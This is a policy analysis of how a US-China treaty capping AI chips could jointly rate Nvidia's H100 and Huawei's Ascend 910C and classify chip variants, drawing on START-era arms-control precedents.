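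China might have to wait a long time for that. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. In the meantime, a freeze on the number of chips could give the United States a lead of about 70 to 1 if each side used only its best chips. China's choice would therefore depend on how long it expected the treaty to last and how much confidence it had in its engineers.

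The date of a freeze would matter as much as the counting rule. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026, and Nvidia's estimated output for the year exceeds that total. A freeze at the end of 2026 would therefore lock in far higher totals than one at the beginning, and most of the increase would be in American-designed chips.

### Talks between the United States and China

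The United States and China held their first formal meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement dealt with how many chips a country may have.

In late 2026 the public dispute over chips was about American export controls. China wanted the United States to lift them and did not offer to limit its own chips. Neither government appears to have proposed a shared cap, a freeze or a joint method of rating chips.

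Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, so they suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving to the full agreement in stages. Exchanging specifications for a few chip models could be one such measure, since neither side would have to give up any chips.

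## How the H100 and the Ascend 910C could be rated jointly

Neither the US nor China, nor any research group, appears to have published a procedure for two rival states to rate a chip together. This section builds one from precedents, mainly START's missile rules, MLPerf's tests and US export licensing. Nobody has officially proposed this procedure, which is used here to rate Huawei's Ascend 910C and the SXM version of Nvidia's H100.

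### From declaration to annex

The government of the designer's country would first declare the chip's exact version, number of active cores (repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits), top clock speed, memory and power draw. A name alone would not identify the chip, because "H100" covers at least three versions, and Huawei's engineers call the 910C "Ascend 910" in their papers, a name the company first gave to a 2019 chip.

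The other side would then choose sample chips at random from the identifiers in the latest data exchange, so that the owner couldn't send its slowest ones. Suppose that one chip in 20 is faster than declared. A sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95.

START let the host choose where to exhibit a missile. This would work less well for chips, because whoever runs the laboratory controls the power and cooling. A laboratory in a third country, such as Switzerland, would be easier for both sides to trust, although both governments would have to exempt the shipments from their export laws.

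Agreeing on the tests would probably take the longest. The obvious candidates are multiplying large dense matrices, reading memory, training a model and answering prompts. The result of each depends on the details of the test. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, measured the 910C running the DeepSeek-R1 model. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second when a token could take up to 50 milliseconds, but only 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. They also converted the model to 8-bit integers, which the 910C handles well, and checked on 16 benchmarks that it stayed about as accurate. A joint test would need a similar check, because otherwise a team could gain speed by making the model less accurate.

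Each side could bring its own software for either chip, and the highest valid result would count, much as START counted a new missile at its tested maximum. Google Cloud recommends running matrix multiplications at full load for 48 hours while recording the power draw, which would show whether a chip slows down as it heats up. An engineer from each side would sign every result.

The parties would then list one number per chip type in an annex, along with the core count and clock speed used to calculate it. A government could accept the number while reserving its position on the method, as the United States did with the throw-weight of the SS-N-23. The number would stay fixed until a review date, perhaps two years later, so that owners could plan.

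### Data sheets, joint tests and records

Each chip's rating could be its data sheet figure, its highest result in the joint tests, or the highest result anyone has ever shown for it.

An H100 does 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, according to its data sheet. Zuo and colleagues report that a 910C produces 5,655 tokens per second, or 3.76 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak 8-bit speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak of 1,504 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 752 trillion at 16 bits. That makes a 910C worth 0.76 of an H100.

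Nobody has run a joint test, so published training runs have to stand in for one. In September 2026, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reported training a model of about 7 billion parameters on 64 910Cs at 48 per cent of peak speed, or 339 TFLOP/s per chip. In the same month, *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s at 51 per cent of peak, or 506 TFLOP/s per chip. The 910C's speed per chip was therefore 0.67 times the H100's. This ratio slightly understates the 910C's relative performance, since 64 chips normally lose more time exchanging data than eight do.

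Ordinary users get much less performance from both chips. A 505-billion-parameter model trained on 384 Ascend 910Cs reached 19 per cent of peak, and *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on language models for Turkish law, reports about 20 per cent on H100s. A rating based on typical results would mostly measure the users' models and skills, which is a good reason to use the highest result instead.

The highest results come from short routines that do one job. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Huawei, reports 614 TFLOP/s on a 910C with a routine for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. On the H100, He and colleagues reached 824 TFLOP/s, or 83 per cent of peak, with one matrix multiplication. Someone may have gone higher on either chip, since nobody keeps an official list of records.

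| Basis | H100 (TFLOP/s) | 910C (TFLOP/s) | 910C relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sheet | 989 | 752 | 0.76 |
| Joint test, with published training runs standing in | 506 | 339 | 0.67 |
| Highest result shown | 824 | 614 | 0.75 |

The H100's figure nearly halves between the first row and the second, but that would matter little at the start, because the parties would choose the basis before setting the cap. The ratio between the two chips' figures would matter much more.

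A test on prompts would give yet another ratio. Zuo and colleagues compare their 910C results with published results for H100s running SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The 910C processed prompts at 90 per cent of the H100's speed and generated answers at 89 per cent. The conditions for generating answers were not quite equal, because each H100 handled 128 requests at once and each 910C handled 96, and the H100 took slightly longer over each token.

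Suppose that State A holds 100,000 H100s, and State B holds 20,000 H100s and 100,000 910Cs. These are their totals in H100-equivalents:

| Basis | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Data sheet | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| Joint test on training | 100,000 | 87,000 |
| Joint test on reading prompts | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Highest result shown | 100,000 | 94,500 |

If each state had a cap of 100,000, State B could buy another 19,000 910Cs under the training test but would have to retire 11,000 under the prompt test. The choice between those two tests changes State B's total by 23,000, far more than the choice between the data sheet and the record does. Negotiators who agreed to "joint testing" but put off choosing the tests would therefore have settled very little.

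### Better software and the case for a ratchet

START could count a missile at the maximum number of warheads it had been tested with because that limit was physical. New guidance software could not give a ten-warhead missile the room and lift to carry an eleventh.

Better software, by contrast, keeps raising a chip's delivered speed, on Huawei's hardware as well as in Nvidia's MLPerf results. In June 2025 Zuo and colleagues reported that their attention routine ran at 65 per cent of peak on one of the 910C's two dies. Three months later Liao and colleagues reported 87 per cent, which is about a third faster if both teams meant the same peak. New software raised the speed of the *HyperParallel-FSDP* training run from 36 to 48 per cent of peak.

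Huawei's chips seem to have more to gain from better software than Nvidia's. In a study by He and colleagues, AI agents wrote training software from scratch for one small model on both companies' hardware. The new software beat the standard version by 5 per cent on the H100 and by 15 per cent on an Ascend 910 (probably an older one than the 910C, because the code is written for 20 cores). This fits Epoch AI's view that Nvidia's software is much more mature.

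A treaty could raise a chip's rating whenever someone showed that the chip could run faster, and never lower the rating. That would stop the cap from getting looser as software improved.

But a ratchet would affect the two states unequally. Suppose the first joint test used the older training software and measured 482 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 252 for the 910C, and a second test used the newer software. State A's total would rise by 5 per cent and State B's by more than 26 per cent, although neither had bought a chip. China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that made it switch off chips as its software caught up.

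It would also penalise publication. If a Huawei engineer published a routine that ran at 650 TFLOP/s instead of 614, every 910C in China would count for 6 per cent more. Companies would soon stop publishing, and the record would stop rising even if performance kept improving.

A fixed rating for the hardware therefore seems better, with the cap open to change at the review date. If software had made everyone's chips more useful, the parties could lower both caps by the same percentage. That would still favour the side whose software had improved more, but at least both governments would have to agree to the cut.

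### A ceiling from cores and clock speed

START backed up its tests with a floor based on a missile's throw-weight. A chip has a comparable physical limit, which is the most work its circuits could do if none of them were ever idle:

ceiling = cores × operations per core per clock cycle × clock speed.

For the H100 SXM this is 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 989 TFLOP/s, the same as the data sheet.

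The 910C is harder to rate because its published figures conflict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked out part of the reason from Huawei's older chips. Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and vector units for simpler operations on rows of numbers. Huawei counted only the matrix units in the peak speed of its 2019 chip, but counted both kinds for the later 910B. CSET puts the 910B's total at 8,704 operations per core per cycle.

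The published figures make sense if each core performs 8,704 operations per clock cycle, 8,192 in the matrix unit and 512 in the vector units. Two papers from November 2026 give different figures for the 910B3, a version with 20 cores running at 1.8 gigahertz (GHz). *AscendFHE* (2026), on encrypted computing, lists 295 TFLOP/s, and *AscSpMM* (2026) lists 313. Multiplying cores, clock speed and operations per cycle gives 295 without the vector units and 313 with them.

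The 910C adds a disagreement over cores. Both Huawei papers give it 24 matrix cores on each die. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ascend to Science*, a study from a laboratory in Shenzhen, list 25 and a speed of 378.9 TFLOP/s per die, which fits a clock of 1.85 GHz. For the whole chip, the possible ceilings in TFLOP/s are:

| | Matrix units only | Matrix and vector units |
|---|---|---|
| 24 cores per die at 1.80 GHz | 708 | 752 |
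| 25 cores per die at 1.85 GHz | 758 | 805 |

This accounts for nearly every published estimate. The percentages in *AMLA* and *HyperParallel-FSDP* imply a peak of about 707, the CloudMatrix paper implies 752, and the common Western figure of 800 is close to the last entry. Nvidia's figure of 989 for the H100 leaves out the chip's vector arithmetic, so a fair comparison counts only the matrix units. With 24 cores per die, the 910C has a TPP of 11,325 and counts as 0.72 of an H100.

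A treaty could use a chip's ceiling the way START used throw-weight. The chip's rating would be its highest result in the joint tests or 80 per cent of its ceiling, whichever was greater. The minimum rating would therefore be 791 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 566 TFLOP/s for the 910C. The best routines on the H100 and the 910C have reached 83 and 87 per cent of their ceilings, so this minimum would not overrate either chip.

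The formula does not account for power. Liao and colleagues cite a DeepSeek routine that ran at 660 TFLOP/s on the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. That was 67 per cent of the chip's nominal peak but 80 per cent of the peak it could hold once its power limit had slowed it down, so the sustained peak was about 825 TFLOP/s.

The United States could ask to rate the H100 at 825. If the 910C stayed at 708, it would count as 0.86 of an H100, and State B's total would rise from 91,600 to 105,800. China would reply that the 910C must have a power limit too. Running both chips at full load for 48 hours would settle the disagreement.

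### Low scores and trade secrets

A government could seek a lower rating by bringing slow software to the tests, but an 80 per cent floor would limit the gain. Counting every 910C at 566 TFLOP/s instead of 614 would reduce China's counted 910C capacity by about 8 per cent. The same tactic would reduce the United States' counted H100 capacity by 4 per cent.

A maker would gain more by understating the clock speed. If Huawei stated 1.5 GHz instead of 1.8, the 910C's ceiling would fall by a sixth. Documents can contain errors about half that large even when nobody intends to deceive. CSET found that Huawei had given the clock speed of one 910B model as 1.5 GHz in some documents and 1.65 GHz in others, and that the stated clock speed of another model did not match its stated performance. The treaty should therefore use the highest clock speed the chip can be set to, unless the maker has permanently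 locked it at a lower one.

Test results can also disprove a declaration that is too low, because a chip can't exceed its peak performance. If China declared 600 TFLOP/s for the 910C, the United States could cite the 614 TFLOP/s that Huawei's own engineers published in 2025. This would work less well for future chips, whose makers would have reason to withhold such results.

A laboratory could check the core count by stripping a sample chip and photographing its circuits. The count would include more cores than the chip uses, because makers include spares and switch off the faulty ones. The H100's die has 144 cores, of which 132 are active. The owner would have to show that the other 12 could not be switched back on.

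Opening a 910C could embarrass Huawei for another reason. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, parts that American export controls are meant to keep from Huawei. If American inspectors found the same parts in an official sample, they would have evidence for a prosecution. China would probably refuse to let anyone open a chip unless the treaty barred both sides from using the findings for anything other than rating the chip.

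Software secrets would be easier to protect. If only the highest valid result counts, neither side has to read the other's code, only to confirm that the chip did the work and got the right answer. For matrix multiplication, this takes little computation. If a program returns C as the product of A and B, the checker picks a random column of numbers x and compares C × x with A × (B × x). With matrices of 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes 2 trillion operations and the check about 600 million. A program that had skipped part of the work would almost certainly fail the check, even with some allowance for rounding.

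### Unequal access to the other side's chips

Chinese engineers know the H100 much better than American engineers know the 910C. He et al., most of whom work at Tsinghua University or the Beijing company ModelBest, used both H100s and Ascend 910s. DeepSeek also trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Americans have few Ascend chips, and since the US guidance of May 2025, an American company that uses one risks breaking the law.

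Unequal experience would distort any test in which each side tunes the other's chip. The Chinese team would have years of practice on Nvidia hardware, while the Americans might be seeing a 910C for the first time. Suppose the Chinese get 824 TFLOP/s out of the H100, the Americans get only 70 per cent of the 910C's ceiling, or 495, and Huawei's team deliberately does no better. The 910C would then be rated at 0.60 of an H100, and State B's total would be about 80,000. Setting a minimum rating of 80 per cent of the chip's ceiling would bring the total back to 88,700.

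The parties could reduce the imbalance further by lending each other chips. Each side might hand over 60, with manuals and programming tools, six months before the tests. Washington would have to promise not to prosecute the engineers involved.

The official tests would need chips that both teams could physically access. A customer who rents chips remotely cannot see the machine, and its owner could slow it down without anyone noticing. Renting would be simpler, though, and good enough for practice. Zuo and colleagues ran their tests through a service that Huawei's cloud business offers to customers.

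### Would a formula be enough?

A sceptic could say that joint tests aren't worth the trouble, because two engineers could work out the rating from the ceiling formula in an afternoon. The formula's result doesn't depend on software, so a state can't lower it with slow code and it stays the same when programs improve. The tests also wouldn't move the rating much, since the best published results put the 910C at 0.75 of an H100 and the formula puts it at 0.72. American regulators have rated chips by formula for years without a joint laboratory.

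This argument is convincing about where the number should come from, but weaker as a case against testing, because a formula's result is only as accurate as the figures put into it. Two governments could apply this formula honestly and get 708, 752, 758 or 805 for the same chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and across that many chips the difference between the lowest and highest results equals the computing power of about 42,000 H100s.

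The parties could settle half of that argument without testing, by agreeing to count only the matrix units. The other half is about how many cores the chip has and how fast they run, which a short test can help settle. For example, if a 910C sustained 730 TFLOP/s on dense matrices, it could not have 24 cores per die running at 1.8 GHz, because that configuration could not reach that speed.

The easiest workable arrangement is therefore probably to calculate the rating from the formula and use joint tests to check the cores and the clock speed. The annex would then list the H100 at 15,824 and, if the tests confirmed Huawei's core count, the 910C at 11,325. The parties could drop the long training runs and chatbot tests, and would avoid most of the arguments about whose software to use.

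Washington would still object because the formula ignores the 910C's large memory, which helps explain why the chip comes much closer to the H100 at answering prompts. A separate limit on memory, like the one in the MIRI draft, would address this better than renegotiating the rating.

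## New chip type or variant, and who settles the dispute

An annex that listed the H100 and the 910C would set ratings for only those two products. Nvidia and Huawei each sell several chips based on a single compute die design, so the parties would also have to decide which of these chips share a rating.

### One die, several chips

The H100, H800, H200 and H20 all use the same Nvidia die, the GH100. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, since it has six memory stacks of a newer type, while the H100 has five.

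| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |

The H20 reportedly has 78 active cores, compared with the H100's 132. That difference alone would give it 59 per cent of the H100's speed. Its actual speed is 15 per cent of the H100's, so each core must do only about a quarter as much work as an H100 core.

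Huawei's 950PR and 950DT share a compute die but differ in memory. According to Epoch AI, the PR has 128 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second, and the DT has 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4,000. Huawei designed the PR for reading prompts, which is mostly arithmetic, and the DT for work that needs faster memory, such as writing answers. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made two versions because China can produce plenty of the slower memory but not much of the faster kind. It also mentions a 950DT with 96 gigabytes, so the 950DT name may itself cover two products.

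### How makers disable and sort chips

A single flaw can ruin part of a die, and large dies are more likely to have one. If flaws fall at random, then

share of dies without a flaw = e^(−area × flaws per unit of area).

Suppose a factory has one flaw per 10 square centimetres (an invented figure). About 44 per cent of dies the size of the H100's would be flawless. Huawei used two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C and two of about 400 in the 950. The smaller dies would raise this factory's share of flawless dies from 51 to 67 per cent.

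Throwing away every die with a fault would be expensive, so the maker tests each die, switches off the faulty parts and sorts the dies into faster and slower models. It can switch off a core permanently by burning out a fuse, or less permanently through firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip.

CSET found at least four models of Huawei's 910B, with between 20 and 25 active cores. The fastest reaches 400 TFLOP/s, while the 910B4 reaches only 280 and has half the memory bandwidth. CSET suggests that either every die has 32 cores and manufacturing defects left only 20 to 25 usable, or Huawei designed a smaller die with fewer cores. The difference would matter to an inspector because, if the first explanation is right, some slower models may contain working cores that Huawei switched off only because it had orders for the cheaper chip.

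### A percentage test for chips

No published treaty draft appears to contain a test for new chip types. One modelled on START's could class a chip as new if it differed from every listed type in at least one of these respects:

- the design or number of its compute dies
- TPP, by at least 10 per cent

Any other chip would be a variant and keep its parent's rating. A broader version of the test would add a third criterion, a difference of at least 20 per cent in memory bandwidth. The table compares each chip with one close relative.

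| Chip | Compared with | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Result by speed | Result by speed or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | H100 SXM | −16% | +16% | new type | new type |
| H100 PCIe | H100 SXM | −24% | −40% | new type | new type |
| H800 | H100 SXM | 0 | 0 | variant | variant |
| H200 | H100 SXM | 0 | +43% | variant | new type |
| H20 | H100 SXM | −85% | +19% | new type | new type |
| 910B4 | 910B3 | −8% or −11% | −50% | unclear | new type |
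| 950DT | 950PR | 0 | +150% | variant | new type |

Some of these answers are odd. The two smaller H100s count as new types although they share the SXM's name and die, and the 950DT counts as a variant of a chip with 40 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

The order in which the parties list chips also affects how they are counted. The PCIe is 24 per cent slower than the SXM but only 9.5 per cent slower than the NVL. If the parties listed the NVL first, the PCIe would be a variant of it and count for about 10 per cent more than its speed justifies. If they listed the PCIe first, both would be new types, because the NVL is 10.5 per cent faster than the PCIe.

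Whether the 910B4 is a new type or a variant depends on one doubtful figure, its speed. The stated speed of 280 TFLOP/s is 11 per cent below the 910B3's 313, which makes it a new type. CSET's calculation from cores and clock speed gives 287, or 8 per cent below, which makes it a variant.

The die criterion is also necessary. Without it, Huawei's 910C would count as a variant of Nvidia's H100 PCIe, because their TPPs differ by only 6 per cent.

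A bigger problem is that a maker could easily use the margin. Meeting START's definition took serious engineering work, but a chip maker can change a chip's speed by changing its clock setting. Raising the H100's clock from 1.83 to 1.99 gigahertz would make it almost 9 per cent faster, and it would keep its old rating under this test. A state with 100,000 H100s would gain the equivalent of nearly 9,000 more.

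Giving every version its own rating from the formula for cores and clock speed would be simpler. START couldn't do this, because no formula could show how many warheads a country meant to put on an existing missile. If every version had its own rating, the percentage test would decide only whether engineers from both sides had to test a chip together. That would still be useful, because CSET tracks more than 180 AI chip products from over 30 Chinese organisations, which is too many to test jointly.

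START also had a smaller margin, for variants, that would be worth copying. According to the US commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, a missile's owner had to declare it a variant if its dimensions differed from others of its type by more than 3 per cent, but not by enough to make it a new type. Under a similar rule for chips, inspectors would at least know which versions to expect.

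### What changes if memory counts

Suppose a chip's rating were the average of its TPP and memory bandwidth, each divided by the H100's figure. The equal weights are arbitrary, and different weights would change every number in the last column except the H100's.

| Chip | By TPP alone | By TPP and bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| B300 | 3.41 | 2.90 |
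| 910C | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 950PR | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 950DT | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The combined rating clearly separates the 950PR from the 950DT, and the H20 counts for more than four times as much. It also raises the ratings of most of the Chinese chips and lowers the B300's, so under equal caps Washington would have a reason to want memory included and Beijing would have a reason to want it left out.

Beijing could cite START to argue that Huawei does not create a new chip type when it packages the same die with better memory. Under START, a missile did not become a new type when its owner moved it from a silo to a submarine. But moving a missile did not change how many warheads it carried, whereas faster memory does change how much work a chip gets done.

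Counting memory would also make rating errors harder to find at the factory. A monitor who counts dies there knows how much arithmetic speed is leaving the factory. To rate the dies by memory as well, the monitor would have to follow them to the packaging plant and record how many became PRs and how many became DTs.

### The H20 as a downloaded missile

The H20 resembles a downloaded missile, because it has the H100's die but only a small part of its speed. It could have any of three ratings:

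| Basis | TPP | H100-equivalents for 100,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 2,368 | 15,000 |
| 78 cores at full speed | about 9,350 | 59,000 |
| All 132 cores at full speed | 15,824 | 100,000 |

The choice depends on whether anyone can restore what Nvidia removed. Owners have restored disabled capacity in consumer products. In 2009, buyers of some AMD processors found that a motherboard setting could switch on cores AMD had disabled, though not always reliably. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. It soon mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit on one model, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that removed the limit.

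These cases show that limits set in software are weak, but they are less informative about data-centre chips that the maker limited by burning out fuses. Nvidia does not seem to have published how it slowed the H20, and nobody appears to have shown one running faster than Nvidia's specification. Chinese companies have had a strong reason to try, so the lack of any known success suggests that it is difficult, although a company that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

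If the limit is in firmware, the chip's designer is probably best able to lift it. Modern chips usually accept only firmware that carries the designer's digital signature, which a Chinese owner of H20s could not get without Nvidia's help. The lower rating therefore seems reasonable for an H20 in China. This reasoning does not apply to a 910B4, because Huawei would hold the signing key and would have to obey the same government as most of the chip's owners.

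If chips were slowed by a maker under the same government as their owner, the higher rating should probably apply until the maker proves that the change is permanent. The maker could explain its method at an exhibition and give the other side's engineers sample chips and six months to reverse the change. The parties could also adapt START's ceiling on downloading, perhaps by letting slowed chips reduce a state's counted total by no more than a tenth of its cap. They could also borrow SALT II's rule that one test counted for a whole type, so that if anyone ever ran one H20 at a higher speed, every H20 would get the higher rating.

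### How the treaty commissions worked

The United States and Russia had an argument of this kind under New START. The US Navy had converted 56 submarine launch tubes, four on each of 14 boats, so that they could no longer fire missiles, and the Air Force had made 41 B-52H bombers unable to carry nuclear weapons. The United States no longer counted these 97 tubes and bombers toward the treaty's limits. When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, but on Russia's reading it had 897.

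The question went to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had not settled it when Russia suspended the treaty five years later. The American count remained in use in the meantime.

Each of the four treaties, or groups of treaties, had a commission like this. The commissions met in private and decided by consensus, so in a two-member commission each government had a veto. None had a judge or an outside expert to break a tie.

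| Treaty | Commission | While the parties disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| SALT | Standing Consultative Commission | the owner could keep deploying the missile |
| START | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | the owner's throw-weight figure stood |
| New START | Bilateral Consultative Commission | the owner's count stood |
| CFE | Joint Consultative Group | a new tank presumably counted if it met the definition |

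In the first three treaties, delay normally helped the owner of the disputed weapon, as it did with the SS-25. START let each owner choose the features that distinguished one variant from another, and if an inspector was dissatisfied, the inspector's government could only take the matter to the commission. New START let either side raise a suspected new kind of weapon, but the owner did not have to delay deployment while the two sides discussed it.

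The commissions could still be useful when neither side had much to lose. In 1973 American officials noticed that the Soviet Union was digging extra silos in its missile fields and suspected they were for missiles. The Soviet side said in the SALT commission that they were hardened control posts. After further discussion and more intelligence, the United States accepted this and closed the matter in 1977. START later defined such silos and banned converting them into launchers.

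A commission also works only while both governments attend. Russia postponed the New START commission's November 2022 session in Cairo, and the commission did not meet again before the treaty expired.

### Slow commissions and fast chips

The dispute over what the silos were for took four years to settle, and the one over the status of 97 launchers and bombers was still unsettled after five. Such delays may be tolerable for weapons that stay in service for decades, but the Institute for Progress estimates that recent generations of AI chips have been used to train leading models for only about four years. A dispute as long as the one over the silos could therefore outlast the period when a chip matters most.

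New chips are also arriving faster. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia used to release a new generation every two to three years and now releases one about every year. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built from the 950DT began operating that November. The 950DT's successor, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). A commission that met twice a year might have one meeting about the 950DT before the 960DT arrived.

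Rating chips in advance from announced plans would not keep the rating body ahead of new releases for long, because those plans change. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that Huawei has moved its next chips forward by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit speed of one of them, the 960PR. If 4-bit speed determined that chip's TPP, a rating based on the earlier expectations would have been half what it should be.

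### Rating a chip while the parties argue

Many chips would go into service before the parties agreed on their ratings, so the rule for unrated chips could matter as much as the ratings. The obvious options are to give an unrated chip the highest rating already on the list, the maker's own figure, or a rating from a provisional formula.

The first option resembles the American presumption that puts advanced chips in the strictest export class until a factory can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that designers may misstate a chip's performance and that factories often can't detect this. A contract may forbid a factory from studying the design file, and even if the factory can study it, the file may not show how fast the chip is. A customer could also order modest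 dies and have another company combine them into one powerful chip.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier told factories to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its limits. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, lists the ways to overcome the presumption that a chip exceeds those limits. An approved or authorised designer can supply a data sheet. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that threshold rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

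The agency prefers these measures because the companies can check them. A treaty could use the transistor count in the same way to set a provisional rating. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors. Epoch AI's figures for the 950's die area and manufacturing process imply up to 90 billion transistors, which at the H100's ratio would give a provisional TPP of about 17,900. The table applies each default to the 750,000 units of the 950PR that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026. For the maker's figure, it uses the official 8-bit speed of the 950DT, which has the same die.

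| Default | TPP of a 950PR | 750,000 chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating on the list, if that is the B300's | 54,000 | 2.6 million |
| Transistor formula | about 17,900 | 850,000 |
| Maker's figure | 6,432 | 305,000 |

The maker's figure favours the owner, who would then have little reason to end the dispute. The transistor formula favours whichever company gets the most speed out of each transistor, currently Nvidia. It would also rate an H20 as a full H100, because it would count the H20's disabled circuits.

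Giving an unrated chip the highest existing rating would push owners to hand over documents. But it would overrate a 950PR about eightfold and underrate any chip faster than those on the list. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, for example, would count as a B300. China would also fear that the United States might use its veto to keep a Huawei chip unrated for as long as possible.

A combination could avoid most of this if no step needed a vote. An undocumented chip would count at the highest rating on the list. Once its owner had delivered a data sheet and sample chips, it would count at the declared figure plus 10 per cent, or about 7,075 for the 950PR. The surcharge would end after six months unless the other side had shown that a sample ran faster than declared. In that case, the measured speed would apply from the day the chip entered service. An owner who understated a chip's speed would risk a retroactive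 breach of the cap, and a rival who refused to agree would gain only the six-month surcharge.

In START, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted something close to ratings that take effect without a government's consent. A formula set the warhead number of most new missiles, and neither side could veto the result. Governments might still resist such ratings for chips.
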